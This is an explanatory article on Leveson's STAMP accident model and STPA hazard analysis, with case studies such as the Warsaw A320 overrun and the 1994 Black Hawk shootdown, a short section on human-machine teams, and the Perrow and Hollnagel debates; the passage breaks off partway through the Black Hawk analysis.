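# STAMP and STPA: analysing accidents and hazards as problems of control, from single operators to human-AI teams

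## Losses, hazards and the older methods of analysing them

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a model of why accidents happen, published in 2004 by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In this model, an accident happens when the people, software and organisations in charge of a system fail to control it within safe limits. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a hazard analysis method based on STAMP. Engineers use it during development to work out how a system could come to harm. Investigators use a companion method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), to analyse accidents that have already happened.

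A *loss* is any outcome that the stakeholders refuse to accept. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) includes death, injury, property damage, pollution, a failed mission and a leak of sensitive information. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions in its surroundings. The definition includes the surroundings because engineers do not control them. The designers of a nuclear power plant cannot choose the wind and may have no say in where the nearest city is, but they can do something about the release of radioactive material. The release is therefore the hazard, and deaths in the city are the loss. A hazard must also be a state that the designers never want. "Aircraft closer together than the minimum separation" is a hazard, but "aircraft in flight" is not, because aircraft are meant to fly. Reversing a hazard gives a *safety constraint*,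 a condition that must hold if the system is to stay out of the hazard, such as "aircraft must keep the minimum separation".

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. A few years earlier, a sister ship had sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with open bow doors and arrived without incident, as Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) recounts. Both ships were in a hazardous state, but only one voyage ended in a loss.

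The *Herald* is also an example of what engineers call a *sociotechnical system*, meaning equipment together with the people and organisations that run it. The loading ramp at Zeebrugge could not reach the upper car deck at high spring tides, so crews filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. To keep to the schedule, the first officer went back to the wheelhouse before the doors were shut, which was common practice. The people who decided on the ship's design, the harbour and the timetable did not know how their choices affected one another. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson cites the systems theorist Ralph Miles on the general point that every technical system has a social system above it that supplies its purposes, goals and decision criteria.

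### Safe and reliable

In engineering, a *failure* is the inability of a component or system to perform its intended function, as defined by its requirements. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which anything involved in an accident has "failed". *Reliability* is the probability that something meets its requirements over a given time and under given conditions, and engineers often express it as the mean time between failures. *Engineering a Safer World* defines *safety* as the absence of accidents, which are events that cause an unplanned and unacceptable loss.

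A reliable system can still have an unsafe outcome. A driver who brakes too late can hit the car in front even though the brakes work as designed. An unreliable part can also be harmless if designers arrange for it to fail into a safe state. In some air brakes, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a broken air line brings the vehicle to a halt.

The two properties can even conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure inside is higher and the damage is worse.

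### The feedback loop

STAMP borrows the feedback loop from control engineering. In a heating system, for example, the thermostat is the *controller*, and its goal is to keep the room within a set temperature range. The air in the room is the *controlled process*. A thermometer, the *sensor*, measures the air temperature and sends the reading to the controller as *feedback*. The controller compares the reading with the goal and issues a *control action*, such as a command for heat. An *actuator*, here the switch or valve that starts the heating, carries out the command. The air warms, the reading changes, and the loop repeats.

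A controller uses a *process model*, its picture of the thing it controls, to get from a reading to a command. This may be a single number in a thermostat, while in a person it is a mental model. Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, write that a controller needs a goal, a way to change the system's state, a reasonably accurate model of the system, and a way to find out its current state. If any one of these is missing, control becomes inadequate, even if every part still works.

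Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although identical pedals in the real aircraft did not. An aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, and pilots ease off the brakes when they feel this. Nobody had programmed the dip into the simulator, so pilots pressed harder and for longer. Adding the missing feedback was a better remedy than fitting stronger pedals, which would have left the cause in place.

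Controllers can also act before feedback arrives, which engineers call feedforward control. A driver who sees a hill ahead presses the accelerator before the car slows down, then uses the speedometer to correct the speed. In this literature, "control" includes maintenance procedures, regulation, insurance, workplace culture and a person's own self-interest as well as devices, because all of these limit what a system does.

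### How the older methods work

Industries developed different ways of identifying hazards, most of which *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) traces to the decades after the Second World War. Makers of commercial aircraft set a reliability target for each component, nuclear engineers used multiple independent barriers, and chemical companies developed their own techniques under pressure from insurers. The American missile programmes had the most difficult start. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during testing within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. The discipline of system safety came out of those programmes, along with the practice of looking for hazards before the first accident.

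Most of the older methods treat an accident as a *chain of events*. The textbook example is a steel pressure tank. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank ruptures at its working pressure, and fragments fly out and injure someone or wreck equipment. The analyst works out which event led to which, then looks for ways to break the chain. A coating keeps moisture off the metal, thicker walls leave a margin for corrosion, operators can lower the pressure as the tank ages, and a mesh screen catches the fragments.

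*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) works forwards from the components. The analyst lists them, writes down the ways each could fail, and traces every failure to its effect on the whole system. For the tank, one entry might be a relief valve that sticks shut. A variant, failure modes and effects criticality analysis (FMECA), keeps only the failures that can lead to a critical loss.

*Fault tree analysis* works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts from one unwanted state, the "top event", and traces its possible causes downwards through logic gates. The *Fault Tree Handbook*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued in 1981, compares this reasoning to that of Sherlock Holmes. An OR gate means that any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur together. For example, "the tank ruptures" might sit above an OR gate with two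 branches, one for metal too weak to hold normal pressure and one for pressure too high even for sound metal. The second branch leads to an AND gate, because the pressure regulator and the relief valve must both stick.

If the analyst has failure rates, the tree also yields a probability. For independent faults A and B the rules are

- AND gate: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)
- OR gate: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

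Suppose that the regulator and the relief valve each have a one in a thousand chance of being stuck when needed. The chance that both are stuck is one in a million if the two faults are independent, but much higher if the same corrosion can jam both. The *Fault Tree Handbook* also warns that an analyst who duplicates equipment, and so reduces the chance of a fault from one in a thousand to one in a million, may have left out of the tree another event that has a one in ten thousand chance of occurring. That event then dominates the risk, making the system about a hundred times less safe than the calculation suggests.

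*Hazard and operability analysis* (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. It starts with the ways a process could deviate from what its designers intended, whereas the other two methods deal mainly with failures. A team goes through the plant design section by section and combines a quantity such as flow, pressure or temperature with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse". For "more pressure" in the tank, the team discusses what could cause it, what would follow, and what protection exists.

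The *Swiss cheese model*, developed by the psychologist James Reason, is a picture of accidents more than a procedure. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compares an organisation's defences to slices of cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. One hole seldom does any harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up. The holes are either *active failures*, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, or *latent conditions*, which are weaknesses left by decisions made elsewhere, often long before. On the *Herald*, one active failure was that the crewman responsible for closing the doors was asleep in his cabin. The latent conditions included the lack of a wheelhouse light to show whether the doors were shut and the lack of dividers on the car deck to stop water from running across it. An investigator using this model asks which defences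 had gaps and what caused them.

Writers on accident analysis disagree about how much the Swiss cheese model improves on the chain of events. Leveson and Thomas call dominoes, cheese slices and chains of failure events essentially equivalent. Wong and Pawlicki also class Reason's Swiss cheese model as linear, but they see a large difference from the domino model of the 1930s, in which nearly every domino stood for something about the worker. Reason's model leads investigators to examine management, which has a practical benefit. In a radiotherapy clinic, one flaw in training can cause a wrongly positioned patient one week and badly marked anatomy the next, so fixing the training does more good than correcting either mistake. Wong and Pawlicki seem right that examining management is an improvement, whatever the two models have in common.

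None of these methods is obsolete. An early risk calculation for NASA's Apollo programme gave such a poor chance of success that the agency gave up quantitative risk analysis and relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), it turned to fault trees and probabilities only after it lost the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Leveson argues that something further is needed because accidents also happen when every part works as specified.

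### From STAMP to human-AI teams

Leveson's 2004 paper in *Safety Science* introduced STAMP. *Engineering a Safer World*, published at the turn of 2011 to 2012, set out the theory at book length. The *STPA Handbook* of March 2018 turned it into working instructions, and those who commented on its drafts included people at Boeing, Ford, General Motors and the US Air Force. The 2004 paper already described humans as sharing control with automation and moving up to higher-level decisions, which the automation carried out. Two extensions of STPA address interactions between several controllers. Kip Johnson's STPA-Coordination (2017) covers decision-makers who depend on one another, and Andrew Kopeikin's STPA-Teaming (2024) covers controllers who jointly control one process.

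A *human-AI team* consists of people and autonomous agents that depend on each other to control something. Most engineers say "human-autonomy team". Neogi, Graydon and colleagues at NASA prefer "human-machine team" in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (2025). They require a machine teammate to be free to act and decide independently, and to be able to scan its surroundings, analyse them, make decisions towards its goal and learn from what happens. They judged that existing systems could not do all of this.

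Someone who sets a thermostat is using a tool. The person picks the temperature, the device switches the heating, and neither takes over the other's job. In a team, the roles can change. A pilot may hand the controls to the software and take them back, both may have authority over the same function at once, or the division may shift with the phase of flight. Unlike the thermostat, each of these arrangements can leave it unclear who is in control at a given moment and whether the whole team agrees on who it is.

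One team member may also have the authority to perform an action while another is responsible for the result. Neogi and colleagues give the example of electric aircraft that take off vertically and then fly on wings. Studies found these aircraft hard to control during the change from wing-borne flight back to vertical lift, so designers proposed an automatic hover mode. This mode might engage by itself below a certain speed or command the rate at which the aircraft slows down. Some versions would make the pilot less aware of what the aircraft is doing and add the job of monitoring the displays and the automation.

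Monitoring takes work and does not always succeed. A group at Pennsylvania State University simulated a day of drone deliveries with five electric vehicles and 60 flights, and gave one vehicle a degraded battery, so that it would eventually have taken off without enough energy to finish its flight. None of the several forms of monitoring the group tried was perfect, and accuracy depended heavily on which team member had which information and when the check took place. The simulation covered one small delivery business, so it cannot provide error rates for other teams, but it shows that naming someone as the monitor achieves little unless that person also has the right information at the right time.

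Aviation rules are still written for equipment that serves as a tool. US airworthiness standards require equipment to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene, and Neogi and colleagues point out that these requirements assume an aircraft that serves a responsible pilot. The standard hazard assessment for aircraft also requires the analyst to state how the crew will respond to each failure. Where pilots and equipment have divided the work in the same way for decades, analysts can often do this from experience. Where the division is new, or changes in flight, someone has to study how the crew will respond.

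## Why STAMP treats safety as a problem of control

Leveson's argument for STAMP has three premises. Safety is a property of a whole system, so examining the parts one at a time cannot show whether the system is safe. Some accidents happen even though every part works as specified. And an investigator who explains an accident as a chain of events has to choose where the chain begins. Leveson concludes from these premises that investigators should ask which safety constraints were not enforced, and why, instead of looking for the event that started the accident.

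### Safety as an emergent property

Systems theorists call a property *emergent* when it appears only at the level of the whole system. The shape of an apple depends on its cells, but "shape of an apple" means nothing when applied to a single cell. *Engineering a Safer World* treats safety as an emergent property. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but cannot call the valve safe without knowing which plant it will go into. A gun is as reliable in a crowded shopping mall as in an empty desert, but firing it is safe only in the desert.

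Engineers usually study a complicated system by examining its parts separately. That works if the parts behave the same way alone as together and their interactions are simple. When a system has very many interchangeable parts, as a gas does, averages work instead. According to Leveson, complex software, organisations and many modern machines have too many interactions to be studied part by part and too much structure to be described by averages.

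A part's reliability also depends on its surroundings. A pump that runs for years in clean water may seize within a week in sandy water. Leveson grants in a footnote that heat or magnetic interference can change a part's reliability, but argues that engineers can still define and measure a basic reliability for the part alone, whereas calling a part "safe" has no meaning without reference to a particular system. That seems right, but it does not rule out working from the parts, because someone who knows the parts and how they connect can often predict what the whole will do. The argument therefore also needs cases in which good parts formed a dangerous system.

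### Accidents in which nothing breaks

NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its legs and software both met their requirements. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the movement produced brief spurious signals. Engineers expected this noise, but the people who wrote the software had been told that such signals meant touchdown, so the program shut down the descent engines early. Leveson calls this a *component interaction accident*, as opposed to a *component failure accident* such as the bursting of a corroded tank.

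In ordinary speech, the wrong requirement was a failure, and "nothing failed" is true only in the narrow engineering sense. That sense is useful here because the standard remedies address only failures of that kind. A backup computer running the same program, for example, would have shut down the engines at the same moment. Leveson writes that accidents like the lander's are becoming more frequent as designs grow more complex, but individual cases can't establish a trend or show how common such accidents are.

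### Where the chain of events begins

In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilot had asked for clearance to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo, and later typed "R" into the flight computer. That selected a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Nobody disputes the pilot's request or the later entry, but *Engineering a Safer World* lists seven plausible explanations of the link between them. The pilot was in a hurry and did not check the new course. The other pilot did not verify the entry. The chart and the computer used different names for the same beacon. The computer did not indicate that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest. The airline had not trained its crews on duplicate names, the chart supplier had not warned the airlines, and no international standard covered the matter.

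Leveson, drawing partly on the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, gives several reasons why investigators stop tracing causes backwards. They may reach a familiar kind of event, or one they know how to correct. They may run out of information, which often happens when they reach a person's decision, because the reasons behind it are hard to establish. They may also stop at a cause that doesn't embarrass anyone important.

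The choice can affect whether people die. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the passenger floor collapsed and damaged the control cables, and the pilot landed only because he had taught himself to steer with the engines. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and looked for a way to stop handlers from forcing it. In March 1974 the same thing happened to a full DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died. The US aviation regulator ordered changes to the design only after this second accident.

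An analyst who uses STAMP also has to decide whether to include the regulator, the legislature or the voters. Leveson recommends looking for remedies instead of ranking causes. She follows the injury researcher William Haddon, who advised engineers to work on the factors that are easiest to change, that they control best and that would prevent large classes of accidents if changed. This is still a rule for where to stop the analysis, but it is more useful than stopping at the first person who made a mistake.

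### The overrun at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw, hit an embankment and caught fire. One pilot and one passenger died. The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives the sequence almost second by second.

Earlier arrivals had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew flew about 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. The tower reported a moderate wind from the right. But a weather front was crossing the airport, and at touchdown the tailwind was 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilot banked right to counter the crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left wheels followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

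The A320 has three ways of slowing down on the ground, each with its own conditions.

| Device | Condition for use | Timing at Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift and add drag | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gear legs, or wheel speed above 72 knots on both | Fully extended about 2 seconds after the left wheels touched |
| Thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards | Shock absorbers compressed on both main legs; wheel speed does not count | Full reverse thrust about 5 seconds after the left wheels touched |
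| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both main legs turning fast enough | Began to work about 4 seconds after the left wheels touched |

While the left leg was off the ground, the crew could use none of them. They selected full reverse thrust about four seconds after the first touch and had to wait another five seconds before the system accepted the command. They could not override it. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit the embankment 90 metres further on.

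The aircraft covered about 755 metres between the two touchdowns, and the commission calculated that it would have needed roughly 310 metres more runway to stop. The software does not explain the whole accident, because at that speed the wings were still carrying much of the weight, which is why the left leg took so long to settle. The commission found that the main differences from a normal landing were the high ground speed, which lengthened the landing roll by about 40 per cent, and the late full touchdown. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, warns that nobody can judge whether an effect matters without numbers, especially when the discussion is about a computer.

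An investigator looking for failures would find little wrong with the aircraft. Three of its four main tyres had worn treads, so they could slide more easily on the water, but the commission judged the aircraft serviceable. The investigator would then turn to the crew, who did not react to the tailwind shown on their displays and did not abandon the landing while they still could. The commission likewise gave the cause as the crew's "incorrect decisions and actions", and added that design features and gaps in the manual also affected what they did.

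An analyst using STAMP would begin with two conflicting constraints. Spoilers and reversers must not deploy in this way during flight, and they must be available once the aircraft is on the runway. The designers enforced the first by using compressed shock absorbers as the sign of a landing, but that sign was missing when the aircraft rolled on one leg. The analyst would then ask why each person's decisions made sense at the time. The tower's wind data were out of date. Lufthansa allowed 20 extra knots where Airbus allowed 15, and the operating manual did not explain how to work out the extra landing distance. The captain at the controls was on a check flight, and the instructor beside him gave him a lot of freedom. Both pilots mistook the first bump for a full landing.

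The Warsaw accident only partly supports Leveson's argument. No equipment broke, but the crew exceeded a written limit, so by her definition one component did not meet its requirements. The commission also uncovered nearly all of this without STAMP, and it addressed its recommendations to the airline, the manufacturer and the Polish authorities. The main difference is that the commission called the crew's decisions the cause and everything else an influence, while STAMP does not rank factors this way. STAMP would also lead the analyst to ask which kinds of landing the designers had in mind when they chose their conditions, which the commission did not pursue.

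A fault tree can also represent the Warsaw accident. Under the top event "aircraft cannot stop on the runway", an analyst can draw a box for "landing logic withholds the reversers on the ground". Leveson's book faults such trees only if they concentrate on component failure, but she argues that the analyst has to think of the box first. She describes a US Air Force system with two relief valves, the second a backup that the operator would open if the first stayed shut. An extensive risk assessment correctly found that both valves were unlikely to fail together. But the indicator light for the first valve showed only that power had reached it. One day the valve stayed shut but the light came on, so the operator didn't open the backup, and the system exploded. Nobody could have put a probability on that wiring error, and anyone who had noticed it would have corrected it. The disagreement is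 therefore mainly about which method better helps analysts think of the relevant causes, and settling it requires experiments.

### Could any accident count against STAMP?

According to *Engineering a Safer World*, every accident must involve at least one of these failures: a controller did not give a necessary command, gave it at the wrong time, stopped it too soon or gave an unsafe one, or the command was right and nobody carried it out. "Control" is such a broad term that an analyst could attribute even a meteorite strike on the runway to a constraint that nobody enforced. A sceptic can therefore object that no accident could prove the model wrong, and that "inadequate control" is only a new name for "accident". Hindsight adds to the problem, since the broken constraint is easy to identify once the aircraft has overrun the runway.

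This criticism of the general statement is correct, but it applies equally to the chain of events, because an investigator can write up any accident as a chain. Both are ways of organising an inquiry and should be judged by what people find with them. For that test, analysts would have to write down their constraints and scenarios before anything goes wrong, and someone would then have to check whether they had found dangers that users of other methods missed.

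Leveson also makes some claims that evidence could refute. For example, she follows Rasmussen in claiming that organisations under pressure to cut costs drift towards higher risk, and that this drift is predictable enough to detect from warning signs before an accident.

### Safety without probabilities

STAMP does not estimate the probability of an accident. Many managers and regulators want that estimate because they have to decide which hazards to spend money on.

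Leveson's main reason for distrusting such figures is that analysts often multiply the probabilities of events that are not independent. Her chief example is the Union Carbide chemical plant at Bhopal in India, where a release of toxic gas in December 1984 killed at least 2,000 people. The refrigeration unit, the gas scrubber, the flare tower and various instruments were all out of operation at once. Suppose that a plant has five safeguards and each is out of service one day in ten. If they are independent, all five will be out together with a probability of

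0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or about one day in 270 years. But if a single round of budget cuts puts all five out of service together, the probability is close to one in ten. At Bhopal the company had halved the maintenance and operating staff. To save money it had also switched off the refrigeration, and managers then raised the threshold of the temperature alarm from 11 to 20 degrees to match.

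This is a strong argument against assuming that failures are independent, but a weaker one against using probability at all, since a careful analyst can include the budget cuts as a common cause. Leveson's argument is stronger for software requirements and management decisions, for which nobody has a defensible failure rate. An organisation that adopts STAMP because of such cases will still need another way to rank its hazards.

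### Perrow's normal accidents

Before Leveson, the sociologist Charles Perrow had traced accidents to interactions. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) was a response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow was concerned with systems whose parts interact in ways nobody expects and are *tightly coupled*, meaning that trouble in one place spreads before anyone can stop it. He argued that in such systems several small failures will eventually combine into a disaster, however good the management, and that extra safety devices may make matters worse by adding complexity. If the possible disaster is bad enough, he thought, society should consider radically redesigning the technology or giving it up.

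Leveson accepts much of Perrow's diagnosis but is not resigned to accidents. She agrees that the surest protection against an accidental nuclear explosion is not to build the bomb. But she expects that people will mostly refuse to go back to simple machines or live with higher risk, so engineers have to find better ways to enforce constraints. Her best evidence is aviation, which has very few accidents in tens of millions of commercial flights a year. This shows how rare accidents can become in a complex system, but it does not refute Perrow, who called accidents inevitable but not frequent, and whose claim is about as hard to disprove as Leveson's.

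### Safety-II and Safety-III

Erik Hollnagel, a founder of resilience engineering, also starts from emergence, but he and Leveson draw different conclusions from it. In slides that cite Perrow, Hollnagel (2021) states that knowing how the components of a complex adaptive system function is not enough to predict how the system will perform.

Hollnagel calls what he regards as the traditional approach *Safety-I*. It aims to have as few things as possible go wrong and sees people mainly as a source of error. *Safety-II* aims to have as many things as possible go right. People constantly adjust their work to conditions that no procedure foresaw, and in Hollnagel's view these adjustments are why things usually go well. Investigators should therefore study ordinary work as well as accidents. For managers, Safety-II means decentralising and guiding workers' adaptability, as Provan (2019) describes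 it. Ham (2020), in *Safety-II and Resilience Engineering in a Nutshell*, favours Safety-II but notes that safety professionals still have difficulty understanding the basic concept.

Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, replied that Safety-I bears little resemblance to anything safety engineers have done in at least 70 years. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, separately criticised Safety-II. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, makes her case more fully and draws on medicine. Hospitals sterilise their instruments before infections occur, so prevention is not a new idea. "Going right" is also too vague to guide anyone, because a chemical plant can meet its production quota while polluting its surroundings. Past success can also give a false impression of safety. Clinics had used the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine hundreds of times before a design flaw, together with changes in how the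 operator worked, led to a massive overdose.

*Safety-III* is Leveson's label for the approach based on systems theory, which includes STAMP. *Safety III; more of a prequel than a sequel*, a reply on the Danish patient-safety site Patientsikkerhed, points out that the approach draws on models from the Second World War, and Leveson herself dates parts of it back 70 years. She also wants people to be able to adapt, but argues that they can do so only if the design allows it. They need a sign that something is wrong, accurate information in time to use it, and a way to intervene. The pilots at Warsaw had no way to intervene because they could not override the landing logic.

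Hollnagel's supporters would answer that no design is ever complete. The blog post *safe by design* (2020) sets out their position that operators inevitably fill the gaps designers leave, and that investigators tend to notice this only when it goes badly. Leveson, by contrast, holds that engineers have not finished their job if their system depends on such improvisation.

One of Leveson's own cases also supports Hollnagel's view. She finds it hard to see what he means by saying that things happen in basically the same way whatever the outcome. Yet she describes a nurse who had never given a certain drug before similar operations, and no harm had followed. Nobody told the nurse that a new type of operation required the drug, so she left it out as usual, and the patient suffered. To understand this, an investigator has to know how nurses and surgeons normally hand over patients, which is what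 Hollnagel recommends studying. Leveson uses the case to argue for better procedures, records and assignment of responsibility. Both conclusions seem right. The two positions are also closer than the tone of the dispute suggests, since Leveson concedes that designers cannot provide for everything and that resilience will always have limits.

After the Warsaw accident, Leveson would first examine the landing logic, the manuals and the weather reports, while Hollnagel would start with the many ordinary landings in which crews add speed, touch down on one leg and stop safely. The Polish commission asked Airbus to study an emergency override. This would suit both of them because it changes the design and gives pilots more room to adapt, but it could also allow a crew to deploy the reversers in the air.

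## The control structure and the process model

At Warsaw, the landing software, the pilots and the people who wrote the manual each controlled part of the landing, based on different assumptions about it. STAMP describes this kind of shared control with three concepts: the safety constraint, the hierarchical control structure and the process model.

### Constraints and the four conditions of control

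An analyst starts with a constraint on the whole system and works out what each part must do to enforce it. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson does this for a chemical reactor whose contents must stay below a certain temperature. The designers decide to cool it with a condenser, so water must flow to the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor. If software controls the valves, it must keep the water valve open whenever the catalyst valve is open.

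A mechanical interlock could enforce the same constraint by blocking the catalyst valve while the water valve is shut. Engineers call this a *passive control*, because it protects simply by being there. An *active control*, such as the software, has to detect a dangerous condition, measure it, interpret the measurement and respond before harm occurs. Active controls are more flexible and work over long distances, but they can go wrong in more ways.

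A controller can do this job only if it meets the four conditions that Wong and Pawlicki list. One of Leveson's cases is the public water system of Ontario in Canada, where *E. coli* bacteria contaminated a small town's supply. The conditions for a local water utility look like this:

| Condition | At the utility | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep harmful bacteria out of the drinking water | Nobody treats contamination as their job |
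| Means of action | Add chlorine | Staff know about the contamination but cannot remove it |
| Model | Know how chlorine acts on bacteria and what state the water is in | Staff add too little chlorine because they think the well is clean |
| Feedback | Measure the chlorine left in the water and test samples for bacteria | The water changes, but the staff's picture of it does not |

Feedback also has to arrive in time. Measuring the remaining chlorine is quick but gives only a hint of contamination. Laboratory analysis of a sample is more accurate but slower, so a water utility needs both.

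The process model must contain three kinds of information: how the variables depend on one another, what their current values are, and how the process can move from one state to another. A model for controlling air traffic needs many variables. Managers need process models too. The manager of an oil refinery has to know how well the staff maintain the safety equipment and whether they follow the safety rules. The chief executive of the oil company knows less about any one refinery but needs an overview of them all.

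A process model can be wrong from the beginning, or become wrong later because feedback is missing, late or misleading, or because the controller misreads it. Leveson attributes most component interaction accidents to wrong process models. In the Mars Polar Lander's software, for example, the model indicated that the craft had landed while it was still descending.

### From the legislature to the machine

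In a control structure, each level constrains the level below and receives feedback from it. In a regulated American industry, Congress passes laws and holds hearings. Regulators turn the laws into standards and certification rules, and learn from accident reports whether these work. Company managers set a safety policy and a budget, and receive risk assessments and incident reports. Operations managers write the working procedures, and receive audits and problem reports. Operators give commands to the automation, which drives the machine, and sensors provide feedback on the machine's state. Courts, insurers and unions also put pressure on companies from outside this hierarchy.

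That hierarchy governs a system's operation. A similar one governs its development, and the two need to exchange information. For example, an aircraft manufacturer has to tell airlines which operating conditions its safety analysis assumed, and the airlines have to report how the aircraft performs in service.

The control structure diagram shows functions and authority. Unlike a wiring diagram, it shows which of two people connected by radio can order the other to hold fire. It also includes the regulator, the supplier and the software, which a company's organisation chart would normally leave out. A higher level may dictate every step or only set an objective, and a government regulator is necessary only if companies cannot or will not protect public safety themselves. But somebody must have each responsibility and the means to carry it out.

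Other researchers had already drawn similar hierarchies. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, gives most credit to Jens Rasmussen and Inge Svedung, whose diagram also runs from government down to staff. Within each level, however, they mapped the causes of an accident as chains of events. Leveson had tried something similar in the 1990s, with a layer of conditions and a layer of organisational factors above the events. When she applied her scheme to eight aerospace accidents, it made omissions and biases easier to notice but gave little help in choosing which conditions and factors to include. A control loop at least gives the analyst a fixed set of things to look for at every level.

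### What can go wrong in a loop

Leveson sorts control flaws by whether they occur in the controller, in the actuator and the controlled process, or in communication between controllers. She draws her examples from several industries.

| Part of the loop | Flaw | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions from above | Missing or wrong | A manager gives operators unsafe work instructions |
| Control algorithm, the procedure that a program or person follows | Unsuitable from the start, or out of date | Designers of early pacemakers assumed that patients were adults who would lie still during programming, but doctors later used the devices in children |
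| Process model | Incomplete or incorrect | A typing error in the data for a rocket's steering software led to the loss of a Milstar satellite |
| Feedback | Missing, late or inaccurate | The cockpit displays at Cali left out points behind the aircraft, so the crew did not realise that they had passed the one they were looking for |
| Actuator or controlled process | A correct command has no effect | A collision-avoidance system tells a pilot to climb, and the pilot does not |
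| Communication between controllers | Commands conflict, or everyone leaves a job to someone else | Each group testing the Milstar rocket's software assumed that another group was using the real data |

The Milstar case appears twice because one accident usually involves several flaws, and analysts may disagree about where to put each flaw. The classification works better as a list of questions than as a way of counting causes. The part covering people is the least developed. Leveson recognises that working conditions and values shape what people do, but wrote in 2011 that it was too early to classify these influences.

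### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, in clear weather, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Both services were taking part in Operation Provide Comfort, which protected Kurdish refugees and kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. An AWACS, a radar aircraft with a crew of controllers, was monitoring the zone.

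An investigator using CAST first sets out the events, then defines the hazard and the constraints, and draws the control structure. The investigator next examines the physical equipment, and then the controllers, from the bottom of the structure to the top. After looking at coordination and changes over time, the investigator makes recommendations. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* compare the search for a single root cause to whack-a-mole, in which investigators fix one symptom after another and the same accident keeps happening.

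The helicopters entered the zone, reported to the AWACS and landed at Zakhu, a village just inside Iraq. Half an hour later they left for Irbil, deep in the zone, and mountains soon hid them from radar. The F-15s arrived with orders to check the zone for hostile aircraft before anyone else entered. They picked up two slow aircraft on radar and queried them electronically, but did not get the reply that friendly aircraft give. The lead pilot reported the contacts to the AWACS twice, flew past to inspect them, and identified them as Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq used. Each F-15 then destroyed one helicopter, ending an encounter that had lasted seven minutes.

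The hazard was that a pilot would mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat and fire at it. One of the constraints was therefore that pilots must know at all times which friendly aircraft are in the zone. The control structure that had to enforce it ran from Washington to the cockpit:

- The President and the Secretary of Defense, acting through the Joint Chiefs of Staff, set guidelines for the rules of engagement, which govern when US forces may fire.
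- The US Commander in Chief, Europe, created the Combined Task Force that ran the operation, and had to review its plans.
- The task force commander had to coordinate the Army's helicopters with the Air Force's aircraft.
- Below the commander, the structure split. The Army's Military Coordination Center directed the helicopters' missions. The Combined Forces Air Component directed the Air Force's flights and had tactical control of every aircraft in the zone, including the helicopters.
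- The air component commanded the fighters through a Mission Director on the ground and an officer aboard the AWACS, whose post had the name Airborne Command Element.
- The AWACS controllers tracked aircraft and passed information to pilots. An en route controller dealt with aircraft on their way to and from the zone, and a zone controller with those inside it.
- The pilots controlled the aircraft and their weapons.

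Radio calls, radar returns and written reports were supposed to carry information back up the control structure. The officer acting as Airborne Command Element sat in the same cabin as the controllers but represented the commander on the ground, which a plan of the aircraft would not show.

At the physical level, nearly everything worked. The F-15s' radios jumped between frequencies to defeat jamming, and the Black Hawks could not receive transmissions in that mode. The fighters and helicopters were also on different channels. The helicopters transmitted an identification code meant for use outside the zone. The president of the Air Force's accident board concluded that this was why the fighters received no reply to one of their queries. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, rejected that conclusion. A second, more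 secure query produced a friendly reply for about one second and then nothing, and nobody has been able to explain this.

#### The F-15 pilots

The pilots were responsible for identifying any aircraft before firing and for following the rules of engagement, which commanders had made strict to slow down any confrontation. Their process model contained no friendly helicopters. Standing orders kept all other aircraft out until the fighters had swept the zone. The schedule strapped to the pilots' knees put the F-15s first and did not mention helicopters. The full daily order listed the Black Hawks, but gave their times only "as required". Shortly before entering the zone, the lead pilot asked the officer on the AWACS for changes, who reported none. When the pilot reported the radar contacts, the AWACS crew first told him that nothing was there, and then that there was a radar return, without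 saying that it was friendly.

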